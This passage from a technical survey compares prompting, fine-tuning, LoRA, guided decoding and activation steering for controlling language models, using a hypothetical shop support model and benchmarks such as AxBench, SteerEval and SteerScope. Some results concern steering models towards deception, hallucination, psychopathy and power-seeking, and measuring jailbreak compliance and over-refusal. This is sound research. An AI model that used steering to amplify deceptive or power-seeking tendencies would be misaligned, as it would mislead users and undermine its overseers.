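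Other theorems seem to contradict this. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer in which one trained vector can produce any mapping from input tokens to output tokens. But they chose its weights for that purpose, whereas the shop has to work with the weights it has. For fixed weights, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer can't learn some datasets through soft prompts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in experiments with a network trained to predict tosses of coins with random biases. Soft prompts consistently improved its predictions for new kinds of data, but they couldn't adapt it optimally to a mixture of just two coins.

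### Self-consistency, SASA and Thinking Intervention

Self-consistency samples several chain-of-thought answers to a question and returns the most common final answer. IBM lists it as an input control, next to chain-of-thought prompting. That fits the chain-of-thought part, but the vote leaves the prompt unchanged. Suppose the support model has to decide whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and each sampled answer is right with a probability of 0.6. If the samples are independent, taking the majority of five raises that probability to 0.68.

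In the notation of the four classes, self-consistency is d(p_θ)(σ(x)), where the prompt adapter σ asks for intermediate steps and the decoding function d samples the answers and counts them. Both parts are temporary, so persistence doesn't determine which class the method belongs to. The access requirement favours IBM's choice because counting answers requires only text, but best-of-n also requires only text, and it works on outputs. Self-consistency is more accurately described as a pipeline of an input control and an output control.

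SASA is an output control because it reads the model's activations without changing them and adjusts only token probabilities. It uses labelled texts to find a linear boundary between the activations for toxic and non-toxic text. At each decoding step, it checks where each candidate token would put the text relative to this boundary and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. ITI fits similar classifiers but uses them to change activations, so the same classifier could be used for either a state control or an output control.

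The two classes come closest at the end of the network, where the model multiplies its final activation h by the unembedding matrix U to get the logits. If a hook adds λv to h just before this step, the logits become

U(h + λv) = Uh + λUv

The term λUv is a list of bonuses, one for each token, that doesn't depend on the text. A state control at this point therefore gives the same replies as an output control that adds these bonuses to the logits.

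Thinking Intervention inserts text into the reasoning that some models write before they reply. For example, the shop's software could start the reasoning with "I should apologise and give the delivery date", and the model would continue from there. IBM requires output controls to leave the prompt unchanged, so the method's class depends on whether the inserted sentence counts as part of the prompt. We can't settle this by looking at the network's computation, because a transformer doesn't separate system prompt, user input and response, as Petrov and colleagues point out. The distribution over the rest of the text is the same whether a decoder forces a dozen tokens at the start of the reasoning or a prompt adapter appends those tokens.

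The two differ when the insertion depends on what the model has already written. For example, the software could wait until a refund comes up in the reasoning and then insert the refund policy. No prompt adapter can do this, because σ receives only the prompt x. IBM's choice is clearly right in this case, but it is a convention when the inserted sentence always comes first. Either way, the user needs permission to write into the model's reasoning, which isn't available in an ordinary chat window.

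### A constant steering vector as a changed bias

Other methods fit clearly into one class yet compute the same thing as a method in another. The simplest example is a steering vector. A linear step in the network multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a bias b. If a hook then adds a steering vector v with strength m, the result is

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

The left side describes the base model with a hook, and the right side describes a model with a different bias and no hook. Suppose Wh and b are both (0, 0.5), so the step produces (0, 1). With v = (1, 2) and m = 0.5, the hook changes this to (0.5, 2). The shop gets the same result if it stores (0.5, 1.5) as the new bias. In the original transformer design, the second half of a feed-forward network has such a bias, b₂, and that half's output goes straight into the residual stream. Llama models have no bias there, so the shop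 would have to add one, which also counts as a structural control.

A bias can replace a steering vector only if the vector is the same for every prompt and at every position. CAST doesn't qualify because its gate adds the vector for only some prompts, and ActAdd doesn't because it adds different vectors at different positions. The original CAA steers only the positions after the user's prompt, whereas a bias would also change the activations on the prompt. The toolkit's demonstration of CAA against sycophancy steers all positions, so a bias could replace it. ReFT and rotation calculate the change from the current activation, so in general no constant can replace them.

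LoRA's change also depends on the input. For an input h and strength m, it adds mBAh. If the rank is one, B is a single direction and Ah is a number that sets how far to push along it, so the module is a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. For example, with m = 1, B = (1, 2) and A = (1, 0), LoRA adds (3, 6) for the input (3, 1) and nothing for (0, 1).

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes into one formula. The table shows how each changes the output of a linear step. The values in the last column are for a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and a LoRA rank of 8.

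| Method | Change to the output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change to weights and bias | m(ΔWh + Δb) | 16.8 million |
| LoRA | mBAh | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | mΔb | 4,096 |

Xu and colleagues varied m for all three on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, and the average effects on the target behaviour and on general quality followed similarly shaped curves. The methods still aren't interchangeable, because only LoRA and direct weight changes can respond to the input.

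#### When steering imitates fine-tuning

A steering method that also responds to the input can come closer to fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare a small change Δh to an activation with a small change ΔW to the matrix that multiplies it:

W(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

Adding Δh to a matrix's input h gives the same result as adding ΔW to the matrix W if WΔh = (ΔW)h. Adila and colleagues extend the comparison to a whole feed-forward network, but only to first order, ignoring terms that are negligible when the changes are small. Steering before the network can't reproduce a change to its last matrix, so they steer after it. They do so after the layer has added the network's output to the residual stream, because that output accounts for only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output.

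Their method changes the activation at every layer to

h' = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices and φ is either a nonlinear function or nothing. Without φ, the change has the same form as LoRA's BAh. The paper calls this steering, but it adds trained modules to the network and its training requires gradients, so it could equally count as a structural control. ReFT is hard to place for the same reason.

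Adila and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions and reasoning problems with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. On Qwen3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and their method about 0.9 below, although they write that their method consistently outperforms LoRA. A version that uses single steering vectors instead of matrices, and so is closer to a changed bias, averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. At worst, it lost 11.8 points on a task with long-range dependencies, also on Qwen3 4B.

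Weight changes and steering can each do things that the other can't. Adila and colleagues consider a layer that computes x + WF(x), where x comes from the residual stream and F is the nonlinear part. Changing W affects only the second term, while linear steering after the layer multiplies the whole sum. If x and W are single numbers, with W = 1 and ReLU as F, the layer turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as −1. Suppose the goal is to change the −1 output to −3 but keep the 2. Changing W alone doesn't help, because F(−1) is zero. Multiplying the output by 3 gives −3 but also turns the 2 into 6. Setting W to −1/3 and multiplying the output by 3 gives both 2 and −3. This toy layer leaves out much of what fine-tuning could change elsewhere, but it shows why weight changes and steering that match for small changes needn't match for large ones.

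### Training and guided decoding with the same goal

Preference training and reward-guided decoding can both pursue the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of the reply y and r(y) its reward. The best distribution, which is also the starting point of DPO, is then

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

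where Z is again the normalising constant. To see why nothing scores higher, solve this equation for r(y), as in the derivation of DPO, and put the result into the objective. For any distribution p, the terms with p₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log [p(y)/p*(y)]

The sum is the KL divergence of p from p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. Since Z doesn't depend on p, p* has the highest score.

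Suppose 10% of the support model's replies are polite, with a reward of 1, and the rest are curt, with a reward of 0. The best distribution has 45% polite replies for β = 0.5 and 86% for β = 0.25. A smaller β therefore means stronger steering, the opposite of its effect in the rule for reweighting tokens, where β multiplied the reward.

RLHF and DPO change the weights until the model's distribution is close to p*, and the shop can then sample replies as usual. Soft best-of-n does not change the weights, but if its strength λ equals 1/β, its distribution over replies also approaches p* as n grows.

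When decoding token by token, the exact rule multiplies a token's base probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions after that token, then renormalises. RAD's reward model predicts the average of r instead. For example, if "Sorry" always leads to a reward of 0.5, while "Well" leads to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, both have the same average reward and RAD would treat them alike. With β = 0.25, however, the exact factors are 7.4 for "Sorry" and 27.8 for "Well". The exact rule favours "Well" because later steps can still steer the reply towards its good endings.

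In practice, training and decoding fall short of p* for different reasons. A trained model has to serve all prompts with one set of weights learned from limited data, while a guided decoder relies on rough estimates and considers only a few candidates. If the reward model overrates gushing apologies, p* makes them too likely, and both methods inherit the error. The equivalence does not cover methods with a different objective, such as supervised fine-tuning, which imitates sample replies and uses no reward.

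A fine-tuned model can be turned into an output control. At each step, a developer could run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and add the difference between their logits to the base model's logits, which gives exactly the fine-tuned model's distribution. Adding half the difference would give a milder version, but both models would have to run for every token.

### Prompts as changes to activations

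A prompt can influence the tokens of the reply only through attention, so its effect on them is also a change in activations. The formula for a prefix also applies to a prompt, with the attention-weighted average of the prompt tokens' value vectors in place of W_V s. The share of attention that goes to the prompt, a, varies between heads and tokens, and a steering vector with the same strength everywhere can't match this variation.

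Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. They had a model write a reply with the prompt, ran the same reply through the model again without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at every token. Adding these differences back reproduces the prompt's effect by definition. A constant steering vector could do the same only if all the differences had the same direction and length. In Llama 3.2 3B, with prompts that asked for sycophancy, the lengths at layer 16 varied widely from token to token.

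Their replacement for the prompt estimates the strength from each activation:

h' = h + α · ReLU(w·h + c) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w and c are trained to estimate how strongly to steer the token, and α is the overall strength. With w = (1, 0) and c = −1, the activation (3, 1) moves by 2αz and (0, 1) doesn't move. Without c and the ReLU, this would be a rank-one LoRA module acting on the residual stream.

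To get training data for a trait such as sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with five instructions and sampled ten replies to each combination. Automatic judges removed replies that didn't show the trait or weren't coherent, so the method learned only from prompts that had worked. Training minimised the squared difference between the activations under steering and those under the prompt. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three undesirable traits, with α set so that the replies were as coherent as those under the prompt.

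| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt imitation, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With one layer, imitation did far better than the simple vector. With every layer, a constant vector trained on the same activation differences did almost as well as one with variable strength, and did better on the smallest model. So varying the strength by token is more faithful to how prompts work, but it isn't always needed to get the same result. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that with constant vectors, the later layers move the effect to the right tokens.

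Imitation works less well for instructions about format. Training on activations barely reduced the error for several types of instruction, and training directly on the text of the replies usually worked better. Even then, the version that steers every layer followed 71.9% of the format instructions on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 85.7% for the prompt. A single direction may be enough for "be sycophantic" but not for a layout with several parts. The method also learns only one control for each type of instruction, so it can't distinguish "include two sections" from "include three sections".

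#### Replacing a prompt token with a steered one

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when steering can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. They compare adding a prompt token with steering an existing token in one attention head. Suppose that, before the softmax divides by the total, the last token of the customer's question has an attention weight of 1 and the value (4, 0), and the added prompt token has a weight of 3 and the value (0, 4). Together they have a weight of 4 and a weighted average value of (1, 3). A steered question token with this weight and value would have the same effect as both tokens.

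The steering vector therefore has to set both the value and the weight. Moving the question token's activation three quarters of the way towards the prompt token's gives the value (1, 3). The weight then needs a separate correction, which is possible if some direction changes how much attention the token gets without changing its value. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match exists under this condition.

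The match holds for one query, meaning one token attending to the text. For a different query, the weights of the two original tokens can change by different factors, and a single token can't always reproduce their sum. Zhu and Zhu show that some other queries preserve the match, and that for the rest, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the queries that do. Longer prompts and more steered tokens make a match harder to preserve. The errors followed this pattern in a test on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B. The proof also assumes that all other activations stay fixed, so it doesn't cover free generation.

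A prompt acts from the start of the reply, which suggested to Zhu and Zhu that steering might not have to continue throughout. Their method, prefix steering, applies an ordinary steering vector to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four, and then stops. Unlike prefix tuning, it adds no trained prefix. They tested it on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were safety, sentiment, politeness, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text.

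Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general abilities. It also affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Prompts performed well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering had the stronger effect on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models tend to put answers in boxes by default, which would make prompts for plain text less effective. A prompt is still the obvious choice for the shop's purpose.

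Steering fewer tokens may require a greater strength. If 128 tokens get equal attention and each is steered with strength 0.1, the paper's formula gives a strength of 12.8 for steering a single token instead. In the test, the formula's strength came closest to matching the attention output of full steering. It may not be the best strength for the reply, because a perfect match could also reproduce the damage that full steering does to general abilities.

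### Whether a prompt can reach every steered state

Prompts and steering vectors both change activations, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost no steering vector has a prompt that reproduces its effect exactly. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, and each prompt produces one particular set of activations. The space of possible activations is continuous, so prompts can produce almost none of it. A random steering vector therefore has zero probability of moving an activation produced by one prompt exactly onto an activation produced by another.

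Real steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so they aren't random. The proof therefore treats the gap between a steered activation and an ordinary one as a function of the model's weights. For networks with smooth functions such as GELU, the weights that make this gap zero have zero probability under random initialisation, and ordinary training keeps that probability at zero. Someone could design a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

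Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced unsteered replies. Adding up to 64 examples to the prompt eventually produced similar behaviour, but each increase moved the activations further from the steered ones, so similar replies can come from different internal states.

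An exact match is a very strict standard, since even two differently worded prompts almost surely never produce identical activations. In one of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, their imitation of a prompt matched its activations more closely from the tenth layer on than paraphrases of the prompt did. The proof doesn't rule out such near matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave them for future work. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The shop can check whether a prompt can replace its politeness vector by comparing the replies each one produces.

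Prompts also can't produce every set of replies. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a one-token answer to each possible one-token question, but a one-token prompt can select at most four of them. More generally, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers by prompts of reasonable length. Longer prompts don't always help. If the prompt is much longer than the question, the model will usually give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. In the attention formula, this corresponds to a share a so close to 1 that the question contributes almost nothing.

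A suitable prompt can be hard to find even when one exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question with a single desired answer, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This result describes the worst case, and everyday requests such as politeness are far easier. But participants in the main experiment by Vafa and colleagues mostly failed to reach their goals, although the models could produce every one of them.

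### Same function, different access and persistence

Two methods in different classes can make the same change to a model's replies, so a method's class describes how someone applies the change.

| Effect | Implementation | What the shop needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in activations | Hook | Software that can change activations during each run | Remove the hook |
| | New bias | Permission to edit the checkpoint once | Restore the old bias |
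| Higher reward, close to the base model | Preference training | Weights and gradients during training | Reload the old weights |
| | Guided decoding | Logits and a reward model for every reply | Return to ordinary sampling |
| Effect of an instruction | Text in the prompt | A text box | Delete the text |
| | Vector that imitates it | Activations and gradients for training, then hooks | Remove the hook |

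The effects match exactly only for the constant shift. For the shop, the implementation may still matter more than a small difference in the replies. It could test a politeness vector at several strengths with a hook, then store the vector at the best strength as a bias if its serving software doesn't support hooks. The replies would stay the same, but the control would change from state to structural, and anyone who later downloaded the checkpoint would get the polite model without knowing that someone had steered it.

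## Measured comparisons of effect and side effects

Most of the figures so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few other methods on tasks its inventors chose. Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering requires tests that apply all three to the same model, with the same targets and scoring. Several groups have run such tests since 2025.

### AxBench

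Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found no benchmark that allowed direct comparisons between prompting, fine-tuning and the many methods that act on activations, so they built one. It has 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma models. A method has to work a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, most of which have nothing to do with that concept. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

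O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. For the shop, a courteous reply with the delivery date might get 2, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 2. A gushing reply that barely mentions the order might get 2, 1 and 2, for a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Even a very polite reply would score zero if it were about something else.

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. The sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines, which was surprising because the concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test underrated these autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with their own supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score. Not every selection method helps, though, because a feature that detects a concept well may be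 poor at producing it. Yang and colleagues tried the feature that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. On a small Gemma model, this raised concept expression by 0.11 points, compared with 0.16 for the feature whose description matched the concept.

All these scores depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 steered answers each, and Yang and colleagues report the results to support using the same judge themselves. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, and different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57, so agreement wasn't very strong in either case. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, so large gaps between methods are probably real, but a shared bias wouldn't cancel out. For example, the judge might give too much credit for an obvious mention of the concept, which would favour methods that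 insert it crudely.

The target concepts also affect the results. If the concept were sailing, the support model would have to mention boats while explaining why a parcel is late. The prompts in Yang and colleagues' version, which follow AxBench's template, require the concept even when it "seems out of context", so some loss of relevance comes from the task itself. Politeness fits almost any reply, so the shop could well see smaller side effects than these benchmarks report.

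### From a general aim to an exact word

The precision of a target matters more for some classes than for others. SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tests each target at three levels of precision. When the target is to express autonomy, the most general level accepts any wording that does so. The middle level requires the model to express autonomy through choices that people make for themselves. The most specific level requires the answer to contain the word "self-authored". For the shop, the three levels might be a polite reply, one that is polite by apologising, and one that contains the word "sorry".

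SteerEval has 72 such concepts, spread evenly over three levels and three domains: personality, sentiment and features of language. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Every question has one answer that matches the concept and one that doesn't. GPT-4.1-mini rates the steered answers from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings for Gemma 2 9B, averaged here over the three domains.

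| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The text of the paper says that the mean-difference vector fell from 2.76 to 0.07, which doesn't match the detailed results but describes the same collapse.)

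At the general level, the four methods perform about the same. When the target is an exact word, the mean-difference vector does no better than no steering, while prompting works as well as it does at the general level. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. RePS, which trains the vector on whole answers, did better than the mean-difference vector at exact wording on Gemma, but averaged only about 1.0 on each of the other two models.

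*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* attributes the drop to the deeper processing that finer targets require, by analogy with theories of human cognition. A simpler explanation is that a prompt can name the word. A constant vector pushes in the same direction at every token, although the word has to appear only once and the unsteered model almost never uses it. In the paper's examples, the exact word was often missing even when the vector was strong enough to damage the rest of the answer.

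The result suggests that a steering vector is a reasonable candidate for giving the shop's replies a courteous tone, but that the prompt is the better place for a fixed closing line or a required legal phrase. Adding more examples to the prompt wouldn't necessarily help with exact wording. In SteerEval, a few examples brought most of the available gain for general targets, whereas adding more for exact wording helped less and sometimes made results worse.

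### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested how the kind of behaviour affects the results of steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they calculated a mean-difference vector at layer 15 from five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it or are neutral, each paired with 20 questions. They compared steering with a prompt that told the same model who it was. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour.

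| Category | Prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This fits the large gap for public figures but is less convincing for pirates, whom most models can imitate without knowing much history. Results for formats, the fifth category, were mixed. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters, much as it did for exact words in SteerEval.

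Averaged over all trials, answers steered with the vectors were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, scoring 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88. But Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and both scores fell towards zero at the highest strengths. If the averages include those runs, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. For most behaviours, raising the strength made the answers show the behaviour more at first and then less, so a user would have no reason to choose the strongest settings.

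Steering raised the score for hallucination, meaning made-up statements, more than 60 points above the score with a prompt. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that harmful tendencies are easy to amplify, and they may be right. The damage from steering may also explain the result, because a model that can no longer follow the question will also make things up, and the judge's score doesn't separate the two causes.

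Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger difference between the two sets of training examples makes a better vector. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the difference had a correlation of −0.05 with steering success, indistinguishable from zero. Braun and colleagues found that agreement among the training differences and clean separation along the vector predict success. Both results can hold because a difference can be large on average even when the individual examples disagree. Bas and Novak did find that larger training sets helped, because they allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

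Bas and Novak name fine-tuning, a structural control, as a third method in their comparison but report no results for it. Their study therefore compares only an input control with a state control.

### SteerScope: 23 methods on two models

The most detailed comparison is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It tests 23 methods, 19 of which steer activations, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For each of AxBench's 500 target concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept in only one answer of each pair. Full fine-tuning took too much compute to repeat 500 times, so the results for that method come from only 20 concepts.

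SteerScope has 15 measures. One is concept expression, scored from 0 to 2 as in AxBench. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, both rated by GPT-4o-mini
- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), simple maths problems (MATH) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two scores for social bias (BBQ)
- how often the model fulfils harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (both from JailbreakBench)

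The other three measure how well a control carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its effect depends on which examples it gets.

The next table shows the gain in concept expression and the loss of relevance, both in points on a scale from 0 to 2. The figures cover English instructions and 50 concepts about text rather than code or maths, except for full fine-tuning, where they cover 13 and 15 concepts. A-PSR is Yang and colleagues' name for the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating control.

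| Method | Class | 2B: gain | 2B: relevance lost | 9B: gain | 9B: relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | input | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | input | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | structural | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | structural | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Mean-difference vector | state | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
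| RePS | state | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| Low-rank ReFT | state | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| A-PSR | state | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

On the 2B model, the generated prompt lowered relevance by 0.12 points for every point of concept expression gained. LoRA lowered it by 0.28 points and A-PSR by 0.37. The mean-difference vector lost nearly as much relevance as it gained in concept expression. On the 9B model, the loss per point gained fell sharply, to 0.04 for the generated prompt and 0.14 for A-PSR. RePS showed no such drop, so a larger model doesn't automatically mean fewer side effects.

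Prompts can also have strong effects. On the 9B model, the largest gain in the table came from a single fixed sentence telling the model that it must include the concept even if the answer then made no sense. The model followed this instruction, and its answers became less relevant. The prompts that another language model wrote separately for each concept produced a smaller gain but did far less damage. The difference between these two input controls is larger than many of the differences between classes.

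Yang and colleagues trained A-PSR to imitate the generated prompts it is compared with, then applied it at a strength of 2 on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger one, so it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Judged only by AxBench's overall score, the exaggeration helps. A-PSR improved this score by 0.95 and 1.18 on the two models, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the generated prompt.

#### Adding up the side effects

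AxBench's overall score includes only two side effects, relevance and fluency. To combine all eleven, Yang and colleagues first put each on a common scale:

side effect = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the measure

For measures where lower is better, such as bias, the two scores swap places. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven results. A composite of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range. On the 2B model, A-PSR lost 0.48 points of relevance, which is 24% of that scale but adds only 0.24/11 = 0.02 to the composite. In the main test, with more concepts, A-PSR's composite was 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model. Most of that must have come from measures that AxBench doesn't include.

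Yang and colleagues then plotted the composite side effect against concept expression for every method at every strength they tried. On both models, whenever an activation method had a stronger target effect than the generated prompt, it also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR reached levels of concept expression that the generated prompt didn't, so a user who needs those levels may still choose it despite the damage. Methods that learn their intervention by training generally offered a better balance between target effect and side effects than those that calculate a direction from averages or other statistics.

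The finding could depend on weighting all eleven measures equally. A company that handles medical questions, for example, might care far more about truthfulness than about maths. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked each time whether any other method beat the generated prompt on both counts. When every set of weights was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 89% and 92%. The result is therefore somewhat less robust for users who care about only one or two side effects than for those with broader concerns.

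No choice of weights can correct for missing measures. Reply length, one of the side effects the shop would notice first, isn't among the eleven. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If a control makes the model refuse more of everything, the share of harmful requests it fulfils might fall by 0.2 while the share of harmless requests it refuses rises by 0.2, which leaves the composite unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by wrongly refused requests had little or even negative correlation with most of the other rankings. The shop should therefore look at the individual measures that matter to it.

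Some measures improved slightly under weak steering. On the 2B model, some steering vectors raised accuracy on the knowledge test, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. A small disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the steered concept and the tested ability share something inside the model.

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength for the table on the same questions they used to score it. This favors methods with an adjustable strength over prompts and LoRA, which had only one setting. But all single-layer methods had to act at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and only halfway through the 9B model, so a method that works best at another layer would look worse than it is.

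#### Less data and other languages

The results above used 144 labelled answers per concept. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods with only 24. On the 9B model, LoRA then raised the overall score by just 0.09, compared with 0.69 with the full data, and A-PSR raised it by 0.91 instead of 1.18. The generated prompt, which needs no examples, raised it by 1.06, so A-PSR lost its lead over the prompt even by AxBench's own standard. The two tests used different concepts and decoding settings, but the prompt's score hardly changed between them, so the lack of data probably accounts for most of the drop for LoRA and A-PSR.

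HyperSteer, which trains one shared network to produce vectors from descriptions of concepts, kept much of its effect with little data. But that network had already been trained on many other concepts, so the shop would benefit only if someone else had done that training for its model. With 24 examples, the results also depend on which ones are chosen. On the 2B model, A-PSR's overall gain for a given concept typically varied by about 0.12 between random selections.

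Controls made for English can also behave differently in other languages. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, RePS expressed the concept almost as strongly as in English, with a gain of 0.89 instead of 0.92. But relevance fell by 0.82 points instead of 0.48, and fluency by 0.43 instead of 0.17. RePS kept 57% of its English improvement in the overall score, while A-PSR kept 92% and the generated prompt kept all of it. On the 9B model, RePS kept 76%, A-PSR 96% and the generated prompt 95%. If the shop tests its vector only on English questions and checks only whether Italian replies are polite, it could miss that those replies no longer answer the customer.

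### What happens as the strength increases

Comparing methods at a single strength can be misleading, because almost any method looks gentle when it is weak. Xu and colleagues instead followed the effect and the side effect over a whole range of strengths, for changes to the weights of one matrix, for LoRA and for steering vectors. They used two quantities that don't require a judge. For each question, they took one answer with the target behaviour and one with its opposite, and let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

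preference = log (p⁺ / p⁻)

utility = log [(p⁺ + p⁻) / (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)]

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to write. Utility measures how likely the model is to write either of them, and is used as a proxy for its general ability to give a sensible answer.

Suppose the support model gives a polite reply a probability of 0.03 and a curt one 0.01. Preference is log 3 = 1.10, and utility is log (0.04/0.96) = −3.18. Steering lowers these probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002. Preference doubles to log 9 = 2.20, but utility falls to −3.89. Preference rose even though the polite reply became less probable, because the curt reply's probability fell by a larger factor.

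Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and on ten of AxBench's concepts. For all three forms of intervention, preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths, then curved and finally levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no steering, fell as strength grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Beyond a certain point, more strength therefore adds little effect while the damage continues. Vectors also did best at moderate strengths in SteerEval, and PASTA's performance peaked similarly in IBM's test.

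The utility measure counts only the two given answers, so it also falls when the model moves to other answers that are just as good. For example, a steered support model that apologises in its own words would score lower on utility even if the apology were just as good. The benchmarks that score freely written answers support the general pattern but don't confirm the exact curves.

#### The proposed explanation

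Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary activations lie in or near a limited region, which the model learned to handle during training. Mild steering moves an activation towards the target behaviour without taking it far from this region. Strong steering pushes it outside, where the later layers no longer process it reliably. They describe this with a factor D(m), which is close to 1 near the region and falls towards zero as the strength m moves the activation away from it:

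D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]⁻ᵖ

preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β' · D(m) + b'

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation lies closest to the usual region, L and p set how quickly D(m) falls, and α is the slope of the straight part of the preference curve. The other letters are constants. As the strength increases, αm grows and D(m) shrinks, which have opposing effects on preference, while utility contains only D(m).

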